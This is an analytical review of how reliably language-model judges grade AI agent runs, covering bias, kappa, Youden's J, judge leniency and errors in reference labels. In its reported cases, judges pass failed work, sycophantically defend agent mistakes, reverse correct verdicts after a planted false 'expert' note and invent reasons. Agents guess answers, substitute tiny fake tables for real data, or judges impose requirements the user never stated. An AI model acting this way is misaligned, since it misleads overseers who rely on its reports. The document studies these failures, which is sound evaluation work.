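| At the 96% and 25% limits | 96% | 25% | 90.7% | +1.9 points | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 53.5% | 81.5% | −11.5 points | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0% | 92.5% | +7.5 points | 0 | 0 |

The judge that approves everything has the highest accuracy. The judge at the limits misses three-quarters of the invalid feedback, but its bias is under two points because little of the feedback is invalid. Gemini 2.5 Pro catches more than twice as much of the invalid feedback, yet scores worst on both accuracy and bias.

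A small average bias can also hide large differences between the models under test. Experts judged 86.5% of GPT-4's feedback valid, compared with 95.4% for Claude Opus 3. The judge at the limits would report 93.2% and 95.0%. It would overrate GPT-4 by almost seven points but get Opus 3 nearly right, so the gap between them would shrink from about nine points to about two.

Jain and colleagues also combined the 14 judges' verdicts. A simple majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid items. They then tried rejecting any item that at least four judges rejected. After repairs to missing and malformed verdicts, this rule estimated each model's share of valid feedback to within 2.8 points, but it caught only 30.9% of the invalid items. The rule may be good enough for estimating how often a model gives valid feedback, but it would be a poor filter for removing bad feedback before students see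 it.

### What kappa corrects for

The judge that approves everything would have a kappa of zero, which would make its failure visible. Norman and colleagues recommend kappa for this reason. They tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, where a judge picks the better of two chatbot answers, and raw agreement with experts exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the experts on 85% of comparisons but had a kappa of 0.51. Ties may explain some of this gap, because Norman and colleagues leave them out of raw agreement. If there were no ties and the two answers were equally likely to win, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70.

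Kappa also depends on the success rate. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two examiners who decided from the eyes of 60 dogs whether each dog was fit for breeding. They both passed 52 of the left eyes, both failed one, and disagreed on seven, which gave a kappa of 0.18. When the researchers changed the 53 agreements to 27 passes and 26 fails and left the disagreements alone, kappa rose to 0.77. Agreement was 88% in both cases, and the difference between the examiners' pass rates, which the paper calls the bias index, did not change either. When a judge is compared with reference labels, this index is the same as bias.

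The link between kappa and J explains the change. If q is the judged rate, then

kappa = 2s(1 − s) × J / (s(1 − q) + (1 − s)q)

Kappa equals J when half the runs succeed and can be much lower than J when successes or failures are rare, but the two always have the same sign. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of boundary violations by coding agents, Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on one kind of violation, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two others. The paper attributes the negative values largely to the rarity of those violations. Rarity makes the estimates very uncertain, but it can't make kappa negative by itself. Because kappa and J have the same sign, a negative kappa means that the judge flagged a smaller share of the runs with a violation than of the runs without one. Raw agreement was still high because many runs had no such violation.

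A good kappa doesn't guarantee a low FPR either. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used kappa to guide the design of their own judge but also reported its FPR. They tested an older judge from WebVoyager, a project on web agents. WebVoyager's developers had reported that this judge agreed with people 85.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.70, but Rosset and colleagues found that it passed at least 45% of failed runs. The two results don't contradict each other, because Rosset and colleagues used different runs and a different underlying model, but a reader who had seen only the kappa would not have expected such a high FPR.

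### Choosing a judge by the Youden index

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that researchers should choose judges by J or by balanced accuracy, which equals (J + 1) / 2 and so ranks judges in the same order. Both depend only on TPR and TNR, so they don't change with the success rate as long as those two rates stay the same. They also don't change if a researcher treats failure, rather than success, as the positive class.

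F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, has neither property and doesn't count correct fails. In the three-judge example, F1 is 0.83 for judge A, 0.75 for judge B and 0.80 for judge C, so a researcher who relied on it would choose judge A, the most lenient.

The main argument for J concerns comparisons between models. The judged rate can be written as

judged rate = FPR + J × s

If a judge has the same error rates for two agents, FPR cancels when one judged success rate is subtracted from the other, so the measured gap is J times the true gap. Suppose the agents' true success rates are 40% and 60%. Judge A would give them 64% and 76%, judge B 24% and 36%, and judge C 44% and 56%. All three judges rank the agents correctly and show a gap of 12 points, but only judge C's scores are close to the true rates.

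J is therefore a suitable measure for a judge used only to rank agents on a leaderboard, but not for one used to estimate how often an agent succeeds. In an example of this from *Balanced Accuracy*, two judges looked for safety violations in 1,000 model responses, 83 of which contained one. A "positive" verdict here means a violation, so a judge with positive bias reports too many. The table calls these judges D and E to distinguish them from the invented ones.

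| Judge | Violations caught | False alarms | Accuracy | J | Reported violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 63 of 83 | 133 of 917 | 85% | 0.61 | 19.6% |
| E | 47 of 83 | 69 of 917 | 90% | 0.49 | 11.6% |

Collot and colleagues prefer judge D because it has a higher J than judge E. But judge D overstates the true violation rate of 8.3% by 11.3 percentage points, while judge E overstates it by 3.3. Judge E is therefore the better choice for publishing an uncorrected rate.

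Near this violation rate, judge D's higher J also gives it little advantage in comparing models. A true gap of ten points between two models becomes a measured gap of 6.1 points with judge D and 4.9 with judge E, so judge D's measured gap is 25% larger. However, the random variation in the judged rate, which is proportional to √(q(1 − q)), is also 24% larger for judge D. The two judges would therefore need almost the same number of responses to detect a small difference between models.

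The paper's second example compares two judges at a prevalence of 20%, with J values of 0.225 and 0.20. By the same calculation, which is not in the paper, the judge with the higher J would need about a third more responses. This can happen because J measures how much of a gap survives but not how much noise comes with it.

Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 scenarios, each with three judges and five models. In 75% of scenarios, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the one that ranked the models best, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. This supports balanced accuracy as a general rule, but the simulated judges were unusual because their true and false positive rates were random numbers between 0 and 1. About half of them therefore did worse than chance, flagging good responses more often than bad ones. The advantage might be smaller among judges that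 all do better than chance.

J also contains a hidden assumption about how much each kind of error matters. W. J. Youden, who proposed the index in 1950, wrote that it treats false positives and false negatives as equally undesirable. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010), which discusses medical tests, shows that this is true only when there are as many positive cases as negative ones. If 25 of 100 runs succeed, one false fail lowers TPR by 1/25, while one false pass lowers TNR by only 1/75, so J gives a false fail three times the weight of a false pass.

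This favours lenient judges on a difficult benchmark, where most runs fail. Suppose only 30 of 100 runs succeed and three judges again make 20 errors each.

| Errors | Bias | J | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 false passes | +0.20 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| 10 of each | 0 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 20 false fails | −0.20 | 0.33 | 0.41 |

The judge with 20 false passes ranks first on both J and kappa, but a developer who wanted to keep failed runs out of a training set would rank it last. On an easy benchmark the weights are reversed, and a false pass counts more than a false fail. In the data of Jain and colleagues, where 92.5% of items were valid, one false pass lowers J as much as about 12 false fails. Smits objects to using J by default, but not to using it where these weights suit the decision.

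Collot and colleagues acknowledge that balanced accuracy doesn't fully describe a judge's errors, and they advise checking the underlying counts too. They recommend a single number because one judge can have a higher TPR while another has a higher TNR. The choice between two such judges depends on how much harm each kind of error would cause, so it is better left to a developer who knows what the verdicts are for than to a fixed formula.

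## How one-sided are the errors of current judges?

Andrade and colleagues published bias and dSkew for 14 judges on about 1,300 agent runs. Every judge's pass rate was higher than the pass rate in the reference labels, by 8 to 41 points. Other studies include judges with larger biases, and some that fail good work more often than they pass bad work.

### Fourteen judges on two benchmarks

The runs came from two agents. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to write down its reasoning before each action, completed 47% of the 910 tasks in VisualWebArena. UI-TARS-1.5, a small model trained to operate graphical interfaces, completed 22% of the 369 tasks in OSWorld, which take place in desktop applications. The reference labels came from the benchmarks' own scripts, after the researchers had fixed the clear faults they found in the VisualWebArena scripts.

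Each judge saw the complete run and chose one of the three labels described earlier. Only success counted as a pass. The screenshots had boxes marking the elements the agent could click, or red markers showing where it had used the mouse.

The table below shows ten of the 14 judges, with all figures in percentages or percentage points. "Thinking" means that the model generates a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The last column gives the bias each judge would have, with the same TPR and TNR, on a sample with as many successes as failures. This bias, which is not in the paper, equals (TPR − TNR) / 2 and allows comparisons between judges tested on agents of different ability.

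| Judge | Accuracy | TPR | TNR | Bias | dSkew | Bias at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 55 | 96 | 34 | 41 | 39 | 31 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 60 | 96 | 40 | 37 | 35 | 28 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 60 | 92 | 44 | 33 | 29 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68 | 94 | 55 | 27 | 24 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 66 | 92 | 53 | 27 | 24 | 19.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 74 | 92 | 64 | 21 | 18 | 14 |
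| GPT-4.1 | 74 | 90 | 64 | 19 | 15 | 13 |
| GPT-5 Nano, thinking | 72 | 84 | 65 | 16 | 11 | 9.5 |
| o4-mini, thinking | 78 | 88 | 71 | 11 | 7 | 8.5 |
| GPT-5, thinking | 81 | 86 | 78 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

These models are from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The published figures match an unweighted average of the two benchmarks, so OSWorld counts as much as VisualWebArena despite having fewer than half as many tasks. The table leaves out OpenAI's o1 because its published figures conflict. Its TPR and TNR imply a bias of about 11 points, but the paper reports 22.

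About 96% of Gemini 2.5 Lite's errors were false passes. GPT-5 was the most balanced of the 14 judges, but 71% of its errors were still false passes, more than twice the number of its false fails.

The better judges are better at identifying failed runs. From the top of the table to the bottom, the true negative rate (TNR) rises from 34% to 78%, while the true positive rate (TPR, or recall) falls from 96% to 86%. Ranking these ten judges by recall would put Gemini 2.5 Lite joint first and GPT-5 second to last.

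Part of GPT-5's remaining bias comes from the difficulty of the benchmarks. On OSWorld, it passed 14% of the failed runs and rejected 10% of the successful ones. The rates are similar, but 78% of the runs had failed, so false passes outnumbered false fails and the bias was 9 points. If half the runs had succeeded, the same rates would have given a bias of 2 points.

### What changes the figures

Stronger models are usually less lenient judges. GPT-4.1 had about half the bias of GPT-4.1 Mini, and GPT-5 had half the bias of GPT-5 Nano. Thinking lowered the bias of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 27 points to 21. But larger models aren't always less lenient. Qwen3-235B had a bias of 28 points, compared with 25 for the much smaller Qwen3-32B, and thinking lowered Qwen3-235B's bias by only one point.

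Andrade and colleagues tested the effect of a judge's design by keeping the model fixed and changing one thing at a time. The next table gives their results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on VisualWebArena, with the Youden index (J) calculated from TPR and TNR. A change that only makes the judge stricter moves TPR and TNR in opposite directions and leaves J about the same, whereas a change that helps it tell success from failure raises J.

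| Version of the judge | TPR | TNR | Bias | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labels, with written reasoning | 90 | 47 | 26 | 0.37 |
| Three labels, without written reasoning | 91 | 44 | 28 | 0.35 |
| Two labels (success or failure) | 90 | 36 | 34 | 0.26 |
| Most common of eight verdicts | 92 | 48 | 27 | 0.40 |
| Separate criteria for each type of task | 83 | 53 | 21 | 0.36 |
| Thinking | 90 | 55 | 23 | 0.45 |

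The yes-or-no scale lowered TNR the most. When the judge could choose only success or failure, it caught 36% of the failed runs instead of 47%. Andrade and colleagues suggest that "partial success" lets the model express doubt. Since that label counts as 0, doubtful runs are rejected, and a developer who counted partial success as a pass would lose the benefit. On OSWorld the scale mattered less, and TNR fell only from 63% to 61%.

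Separate criteria for each type of task produced the lowest bias in the table but left J almost unchanged, because the judge caught more failures but also rejected more good runs. Thinking reduced the bias less, but it raised TNR by eight points without lowering TPR.

The researchers also tried 28 versions of the scoring instructions. These included verbal scales, scores from 1 to 10, lists of true-or-false statements, and versions with the criteria reworded or reordered. Verdicts clustered at the favourable end in nearly every version. Verbal scales gave slightly more balanced results than numerical ones, and using more than three levels did not improve the results further. The judge rarely chose "uncertain" when the instructions allowed it.

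In one of these versions, the judge rated from 1 to 10 how confident it was that the agent's work was correct. On a subset of VisualWebArena in which 47% of runs had succeeded, it gave 74% of runs a score in the top tenth of the scale. Adjusting the scores afterwards hardly helped, because no adjustment can separate runs that have the same score.

The paper reports that, on yes-or-no scales, the judge passed 72% of runs when the expected figure was 57%. The 57% doesn't match either benchmark's success rate, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The comparison between two and three labels in the table above is better evidence that yes-or-no scales increase the bias.

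The judge misses so many failures because its verdicts on failed runs are close to chance. Andrade and colleagues sampled eight verdicts on each VisualWebArena run. A sampled verdict was right 91% of the time on successful runs and 48% of the time on failed runs. The figures for OSWorld were 93% and 56%.

A majority vote does not solve this problem, because voting only helps if most of the verdicts on a run are right. If every verdict on a failed run had a 48% chance of being right, a vote of eight, with ties broken at random, would be right 46% of the time. The real judge may pass some failed runs almost every time and catch others almost every time, in which case a vote would return the judge's usual verdict on each run.

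### Obvious and plausible failures

Some failures are much easier to recognise than others. An agent that clicks the same button until it runs out of steps has clearly failed, while one that buys a suitable product slightly over budget leaves a record that looks like success. Weak agents produce more obvious failures, which may be why Andrade and colleagues found that over-approval was worse on runs from stronger agents.

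GPT-5 caught 86% of the failures on OSWorld and 71% on VisualWebArena. The two main agents worked on different benchmarks, so the difference could come from the tasks, the screenshots or the scripts as much as from the agents.

*AgentRewardBench* allows a closer comparison because some of its runs are attempts at VisualWebArena tasks. Lù and colleagues used the benchmark to compare 12 judges with expert labels, and Andrade and colleagues later ran their own judge on the VisualWebArena runs. That judge's precision was 73% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 80% with o4-mini. The best earlier judge in their comparison, WebJudge, was developed for the web benchmark Online-Mind2Web and had a precision of 75%. So 20% to 27% of the runs these judges passed were failures.

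A judge passes too many runs if its recall is higher than its precision, and too few if its recall is lower. Precision alone therefore doesn't show which way a judge is biased. A judge with 73% precision would have no bias if it also missed 27% of the successful runs.

The Gemini judge's precision limits how lenient it can have been. Other figures in the paper imply that about 29% of the VisualWebArena runs in *AgentRewardBench* succeeded. Even if the judge passed all of these, its 73% precision means it passed at most 15% of the failed runs. On the researchers' own VisualWebArena runs, the same judge passed 53% of the failed runs.

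The runs in *AgentRewardBench* came from weaker agents, some of which repeated the same actions indefinitely, while others hit "page not found" errors caused by faulty software. The reference labels also came from people instead of scripts, so the gap between 15% and 53% isn't due to the agents alone. But the gap is large enough that a false-pass rate measured on old, weak agents may badly understate the rate on new ones.

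Newer judges did much worse on another set of tasks. For *SkillTV-Bench*, Han, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected runs by agents that had "skills", written instructions for particular kinds of work. They kept only tasks on which some runs had succeeded and others had failed. Each task's own checks supplied the reference labels. Of the 203 runs in the test set, 47 succeeded and 156 failed.

The researchers tested three models as ordinary judges and combined their verdicts in a majority vote. They also gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a rubric written for each task, and in a separate test let it inspect the files the agent had produced. The paper reports precision, recall and accuracy, from which the other figures below are calculated.

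| Judge | TPR | TNR | False passes | False fails | Bias | Bias at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 47 | 49 | 80 | 25 | +27 | −1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a rubric | 66 | 40 | 93 | 16 | +38 | +13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with file access | 81 | 33 | 105 | 9 | +47 | +24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85 | 32 | 106 | 7 | +49 | +27 |
| Majority vote of the three models | 85 | 30 | 109 | 7 | +50 | +27 |
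| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91 | 21 | 124 | 4 | +59 | +35 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 124 of the 156 failed runs as passed. With access to the files, it could check the agent's work directly, but it still passed 105. GPT-5.2 had the highest accuracy in the table, at 48%, while a judge that marked every run as failed would have scored 77%.

GPT-5.2 also had a clearly positive bias, of 27 points, but it was not lenient in the way that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was. It passed 47% of the successes and 51% of the failures, or about half of all the runs. A coin toss would have had the same bias, because only 23% of the runs succeeded. On an equal mix of successes and failures, GPT-5.2's bias would have been close to zero, but the judge would have been no more useful.

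The 203 runs come from only 14 tasks, so the results are less certain than they would be with 203 independent runs. If errors on the same task had a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 4.6's bias would widen from 7 to about 20 points on either side. Its leniency would still be clear. The interval for GPT-5.2's bias of 27 points would be about 26 points on either side, which only just excludes zero.

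### Why would a judge approve failed work?

Lack of knowledge does not seem to be the main cause. Andrade and colleagues found that a model could sensibly describe how an agent should do a task, such as by sorting products by price, and then approve a run in which the agent had done nothing like that. They offer two hypotheses for why this happens.

The first concerns training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model to earn higher ratings. People may prefer answers that agree with them, so the model may learn to please them rather than to be accurate. Approving an agent's work would then be an example of the same habit.

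The second is that a model may fail to use what it knows when a question is posed in an unhelpful form. A long record of plausible steps could lead the model to explain those steps instead of comparing them with its own idea of a good solution. In many of the false passes, the judge did defend the agent's mistake in its written reasoning.

The experiments compare finished models, so they can't show which stage of training causes the bias, or whether either hypothesis is right. Asking the judge to describe good work before it sees the run reduces the bias, which fits the second hypothesis. But this might also help a model that had simply learned to please.

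Some false passes happen simply because the judge misses the agent's mistake. In one VisualWebArena run, both the agent and the judge miscounted the objects in an image. In another, the agent posted a comment in the wrong place, and the judge didn't notice. To catch that mistake, the judge would have had to work out from the screenshots which small button the agent had clicked. If evidence of failure is hard to see and the rest of the run looks normal, a judge that passes any run with no visible fault will make errors that are mostly false passes, even if it isn't sycophantic.

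Failure to see the evidence doesn't explain every error, though. In one run, the agent gave an answer that nothing in the screenshots or actions supported, and the judge accepted it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a similar case, in which the judge gave 4 out of 5 to code that contained hardcoded passwords and discarded every error message without reporting it. The judge noticed how the code handled errors but misjudged it, calling it "defensive".

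### Judges that fail good work

Judges can also be too strict, and the documented cases often involve comparison with a reference answer. Wahi describes an agent that checked a services contract and objected to a clause setting a revenue target, which a human reviewer had also flagged. The agent explained that the contractor could not control revenue, while the reviewer had written that the clause belonged in a different type of contract. The judge failed the agent because its explanation lacked an expected phrase.

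In another contract, an agent flagged an illegal 36-month term that would renew automatically. The judge failed the agent for overlooking a stray semicolon elsewhere in the text. A human expert disagreed and considered the long commitment far more important. Wahi's report shows that these errors happen, but it is one practitioner's account and gives no rates for them.

A judge can also add requirements that the user never stated. Andrade and colleagues describe a task that allowed a result from either Ohio or Pennsylvania. The agent found a correct one, but the judge required the cheapest option across both states. The agent ran out of steps while trying to comply, so a successful run became a failure. In another run, the judge rejected a correct answer twice, first because the agent had not searched for the product and then because it had not opened the product's page. In both runs, the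 researchers were using a judge they had modified to reduce over-approval.

Misleading information in the prompt can push a judge in either direction. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files, using runs from five sets of tasks, including software repairs, database changes and web research. Each judge first examined a run three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. The judge then examined the run three more times with a note in its prompt saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and confidently reached the opposite verdict.

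The note was false whenever the judge's first verdict was correct, yet judges reversed up to 40% of their correct verdicts after reading it, depending on the judge and the set of tasks. Even a casual remark from someone who claimed to have only skimmed the run changed about one in ten correct verdicts.

In one case, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. When the judge had no note about the outcome, it checked the database and passed the run with 99% confidence. When it had a note, attributed to an expert, saying that the agent had failed, it found the same 200 records and confirmed that they met the requirements, but deferred to the expert and failed the run with 70% confidence.

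The researchers asked a panel of three models, including one of the four judges under test, to compare the judges' behaviour with and without the note. In 67% to 75% of the harmful changes by the two Claude judges, the judge investigated as before and reached the correct conclusion, then gave a verdict that contradicted it. In other cases, judges invented a reason. One confirmed that all nine files were in the right folders but failed the run on the theory that the real test would look in a different directory. The two open-weight judges, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B, more often invented reasons or stopped investigating early.

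A false note could also make a judge too lenient. An agent had to analyse a company database with about 300,000 employees, but it created its own tables with 12 rows and analysed those instead. Without a note, the judge compared these tables with the real ones and rated the work 25% complete. After reading a false note that an expert had found every requirement met, the judge never counted the rows in the real tables and rated the work 95% complete.

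On four of the five sets of tasks, the judges were easier to mislead into a verdict of failure than into a verdict of success. The exception was SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. Brown and colleagues suggest that the agents' own passing tests may have made it harder to persuade a judge that the work had failed.

This experiment measures how easily a note changes a judge's verdict, not the judge's bias without one, because the researchers counted only verdicts that had been correct without the note. A judge that is lenient in ordinary use could still be easier to talk into a false fail than a false pass. The judges also didn't follow the note blindly. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the note overturned 18% of correct verdicts and 30% of incorrect ones, so the judge gave some weight to evidence that contradicted the note.

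Such notes can come from a previous reviewer or from a cheaper judge that screens the runs first. If that judge is too strict, its comments may make the second judge too strict as well, and the two verdicts will no longer be independent.

A judge may also change its verdict when it sees less of the run. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, showed seven models the same runs in full and in condensed form. The condensed versions combined several steps into one, hid the work of a second agent, or removed earlier history. Depending on the benchmark, the models judged whether the task was complete, assessed single steps or safety, or chose the better of two runs.

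Among verdicts that were correct on the full record, about 31% became wrong or unusable when steps were combined or a second agent's work was hidden, and 20% did when earlier history was missing. Judges that answered directly tended to give wrong verdicts, while those that had to assess the evidence first more often gave no verdict. Restoring the missing details corrected 85.5% of the changed verdicts.

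Sheshanarayana and Goli count wrong and missing verdicts together in these rates, so the totals don't show whether condensed records make judges more lenient or stricter. The direction of the error from a missing verdict depends on how the developer's software handles it. If the software treats a missing verdict as a failure, every successful run without a verdict becomes a false fail, and if it treats one as a pass, every failed run without a verdict becomes a false pass. The same judge could therefore have a negative bias in one system and a positive bias in another.

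### Is leniency general?

Leniency is common among general-purpose models that read the record of a run and decide for themselves whether the work is good enough. All 14 judges in the main comparison, from several model families, were lenient, as were two of the three newer models in *SkillTV-Bench*. Rosset and colleagues also found leniency in an older judge of web agents, which passed at least 45% of failed runs. A developer who sets up such a judge should expect most of its errors to be false passes until an audit shows otherwise.

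The degree of leniency is much harder to predict. For judges of the same runs, the figures above range from a bias of about zero for GPT-5.2 to 35 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on an equal mix of successes and failures. Leniency also depends on the runs, since one judge passed at most 15% of the failures in one sample and 53% in another. A bias measured for one combination of model, prompt and agent is therefore weak evidence about another.

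Some judges are too strict instead. The judge in *Interactive Reward Agent* made only false-fail errors, which would give it a bias of about −10 points on an equal mix of successes and failures. Most of the errors in the *CUA-Universe* audit were also false fails. So leniency is better treated as a common default than as a fixed property of language models. A developer who corrects for leniency without checking for it could make a strict judge's scores even less accurate.

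## What if the reference labels are wrong?

Every bias figure so far treats the reference labels as correct. If some are wrong, part of the measured bias belongs to the labels and not to the judge. Suppose a careful reviewer with full information could decide each run correctly. Verdict minus label is then the judge's real error minus the label's own error, and averaging over all runs gives

measured bias = judge's true bias − reference's own bias

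A fair judge looks lenient if the reference labels mark good work as bad, and strict if they mark bad work as good. In the first case the reference has a negative bias, and subtracting it from the judge's bias raises the result.

Label errors can't change the difference in bias between two judges of the same runs, because that difference equals the difference between their judged rates. So the 14 judges in the main comparison would keep their order from most to least lenient whatever the labels were. But the labels determine where zero bias lies, and so whether a judge is lenient at all.

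### A perfect judge with a bias of nine points

Andrade and colleagues compared VisualWebArena's scripts with human labels before and after repairing the scripts. In the next table, TPR and TNR measure the scripts against the human labels. The last three rows are calculated from the published figures and are not in the paper.

| | Original scripts | Repaired scripts |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 58.2% | 92% |
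| TNR | 95.9% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 85.1% | 98% |
| Scripts' own bias | −9 points | −2 points |
| Measured bias of a perfect judge | +9 points | +2 points |
| Measured dSkew of a perfect judge | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The earlier formula for accuracy gives 0.851 = 0.582s + 0.959(1 − s), where s is the success rate, so s is about 29%. The original scripts rejected 41.8% of the successes, or 12.0% of all runs, and passed 4.1% of the failures, or 2.9% of all runs. A judge that agreed with the human labels on every run would therefore appear to make false passes on 12.0% of runs and false fails on 2.9% when scored against the scripts. Its bias would be about 9 points, its dSkew about 0.06, and its TPR and TNR both about 85%, so a reader could not tell from these figures that the judge was faultless.

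Andrade and colleagues credit the labelled runs to *Agent-RewardBench* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2025), but they appear to have confused it with *AgentRewardBench*, by Lù and colleagues, whose name differs only by a hyphen. *Agent-RewardBench* consists of 1,136 pairs of responses to single steps, from which a model has to pick the better one, and VisualWebArena is not among its sources. Lù and colleagues had experts label whole VisualWebArena runs, and they give the original scripts a precision of 85.2%, the same figure that Andrade and colleagues report.

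Lù and colleagues' published success rates also support the estimate of 9 points. On average across three agents, the experts counted 28.6% of the VisualWebArena runs as successes and the scripts counted 19.6%. The same data include a GPT-4o judge, so a reader can calculate its bias against either reference. The last row of the table below comes from WorkArena++, a benchmark of office tasks.

| Agent | Experts | Scripts | Judge | Bias against experts | Bias against scripts |
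|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.3% | 23.9% | 34.8% | +6.5 | +10.9 |
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 17.4% | 47.8% | +11.9 | +30.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 21.7% | 17.4% | 34.8% | +13.1 | +17.4 |
| GPT-4o on WorkArena++ | 18.4% | 4.6% | 11.5% | −6.9 | +6.9 |

On VisualWebArena, the judge's average bias is 10.5 points when measured against the experts' labels and 19.6 when measured against the scripts'. A researcher who had only the scripts might conclude that the GPT-4o judge favours agents built on GPT-4o, because its bias is 30 points on their runs and 11 and 17 points on those of the other two agents. Against the experts' labels, its bias on the GPT-4o runs falls between its biases on the other two agents' runs. The apparent favouritism arises because the scripts underrated the GPT-4o agent by 18.5 points and the others by about four. On WorkArena++, the same verdicts look too strict against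 one reference and too lenient, by the same amount, against the other.

Scripts often reject good work because they accept only one form of success. Lù and colleagues describe a WebArena task in which the agent must find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that answers with a full sentence naming Acadia National Park fails because the script accepts only the park's name by itself.

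### What the repairs changed

Andrade and colleagues aimed to repair only faults that they could fix without a subjective judgement. Several of these faults had made the scripts too strict:

- Some scripts required a step that the user's instruction never mentioned, such as opening the product's page or submitting a changed listing. The researchers added the missing requirement to the instruction.
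- Some task files named the wrong item, page or price.
- Some text comparisons failed because of punctuation, number formats, special characters or time zones.

Other scripts were too lenient. In one group of tasks, the agent had to subscribe to every forum that met certain conditions, but sometimes none did. The script checked only that no new subscriptions had appeared, so an agent that did nothing passed. The repaired version also checks that the agent visited pages where a suitable forum might have been. Another script used an image classifier to check whether the agent had reached a page with a picture of a certain object. It passed the run if any image on the page matched, including thumbnails unrelated to the task.

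A few scripts use a language model to check whether the agent's answer matches the expected one, and the researchers rewrote the prompts for those scripts. In these cases, the reference labels come partly from a model judge, although that judge is given the expected answer. If it shares a weakness with the judge being tested, both will make the same errors, and comparing their labels won't reveal them.

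The repaired scripts agree with human labels 98% of the time, which is good evidence that they are no longer far too strict. It is weaker evidence that they aren't too lenient, because the labelled runs came from weaker agents that often failed in obvious ways. A script that catches every obvious failure may still pass failures that look like successes. The published check also covers only VisualWebArena, so it doesn't estimate the label errors on OSWorld.

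Wrongly rejecting even 8% of successes would matter when measuring the best judges. The repaired scripts gave the researchers' own VisualWebArena agent a success rate of 47%. If the scripts missed 8% of this agent's successes too, and passed no failures, its true success rate would be 0.47 / 0.92, or 51%, and every judge's measured bias would be about 4 points too high. The Gemini 2.5 Flash judge's bias would fall from 26 points to 22, which hardly changes the conclusion, but GPT-5's bias on the same benchmark would halve, from 8 points to 4.

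Strict labels could also make a judge seem worse on stronger agents, because a stronger agent has more successes for the script to reject. The Gemini 2.5 Flash judge caught 63% of failures for an agent with a 33% success rate, but only 47% for the agent with a 47% success rate. With scripts that reject 8% of successes, a perfect judge would seem to miss about 4% of the weaker agent's failures and 8% of the stronger agent's. Label errors of this size would explain at most about a quarter of the 16-point drop, so most of it must have another cause.

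### When the script is too lenient

The canvas print run from the first section shows the opposite error. The script passed an agent that had bought the first search result instead of looking for the cheapest print, so when a careful judge rejected the run, that counted as a false fail.

Whether the script was wrong depends on what the label is supposed to mean. The first result may have been the cheapest, in which case the user got the right product and the agent was lucky. A pass is defensible for a leaderboard that counts outcomes, but harder to defend for a training set, because a model that imitates the run learns to buy the first result. Similarly, Andrade and colleagues object to such runs because the behaviour doesn't generalise to other tasks.

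A lenient script can also hide a judge's mistakes. In another VisualWebArena task, the user asked for the location of an item whose picture included a Black Friday logo. The agent answered "Shaw (Washington, D.C.)" at its first step, before it had opened any page that could show the location. The answer matched the one in the script, so the run passed. The judge also passed it, with the explanation that the location was on the product page, which the agent had never visited. The tables count this as a correct pass because the judge's verdict matched the script's.

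Suppose a script passes 47 of 100 runs, but in five of those passes the agent guessed the answer, and a careful reviewer would fail them. A judge that agrees with the reviewer on every run looks too strict when scored against the script, with a measured bias of −5 points and a TPR of 89%. A judge that also accepts the five guesses is worse but looks perfect, with a measured bias of zero and a TPR of 100%.

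### Are coded checks still better than a model judge?

Scripts can be much more accurate than model judges if somebody tests and repairs them. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, with code that checks the final state of each application. They gave human annotators the runs from 120 tasks and compared their labels with those from the code and a model judge. The judge first read the agent's reasoning and actions to find the steps most likely to contain evidence. It then looked at the screenshots from those steps and could request more.

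| | Coded checker | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Runs where the verdict matched the human label | 113 of 120 | 95 of 120 |
| Agreement on single checklist items | 97.3% | 92.2% |

The checker was wrong on seven runs and the judge on 25. Chance does not plausibly explain this difference. Even if they never erred on the same run, McNemar's test would give (25 − 7)² / 32 = 10.1, well above the threshold of 3.84.

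The published comparison doesn't divide the errors into false passes and false fails, so the judge's bias could be anywhere from −21 to +21 points. Wei and colleagues give two examples of the judge's weaknesses. Both point towards false passes, but they don't show how often false passes happen. In one, the agent had to enter two words in adjacent spreadsheet cells but typed both into the same cell, which looks almost right in a screenshot. In the other, the evidence of failure was a missing output file and an error message in a terminal, and a screenshot shows only part of a terminal's history.

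How a checklist combines its items into a verdict also affects the direction of the bias. If a run must pass every item, wrongly failing one item is enough to fail a successful run, but wrongly passing one item creates a false pass only if the judge also passes all the others. A judge that is slightly lenient on single items may therefore be less lenient, or even strict, on whole runs.

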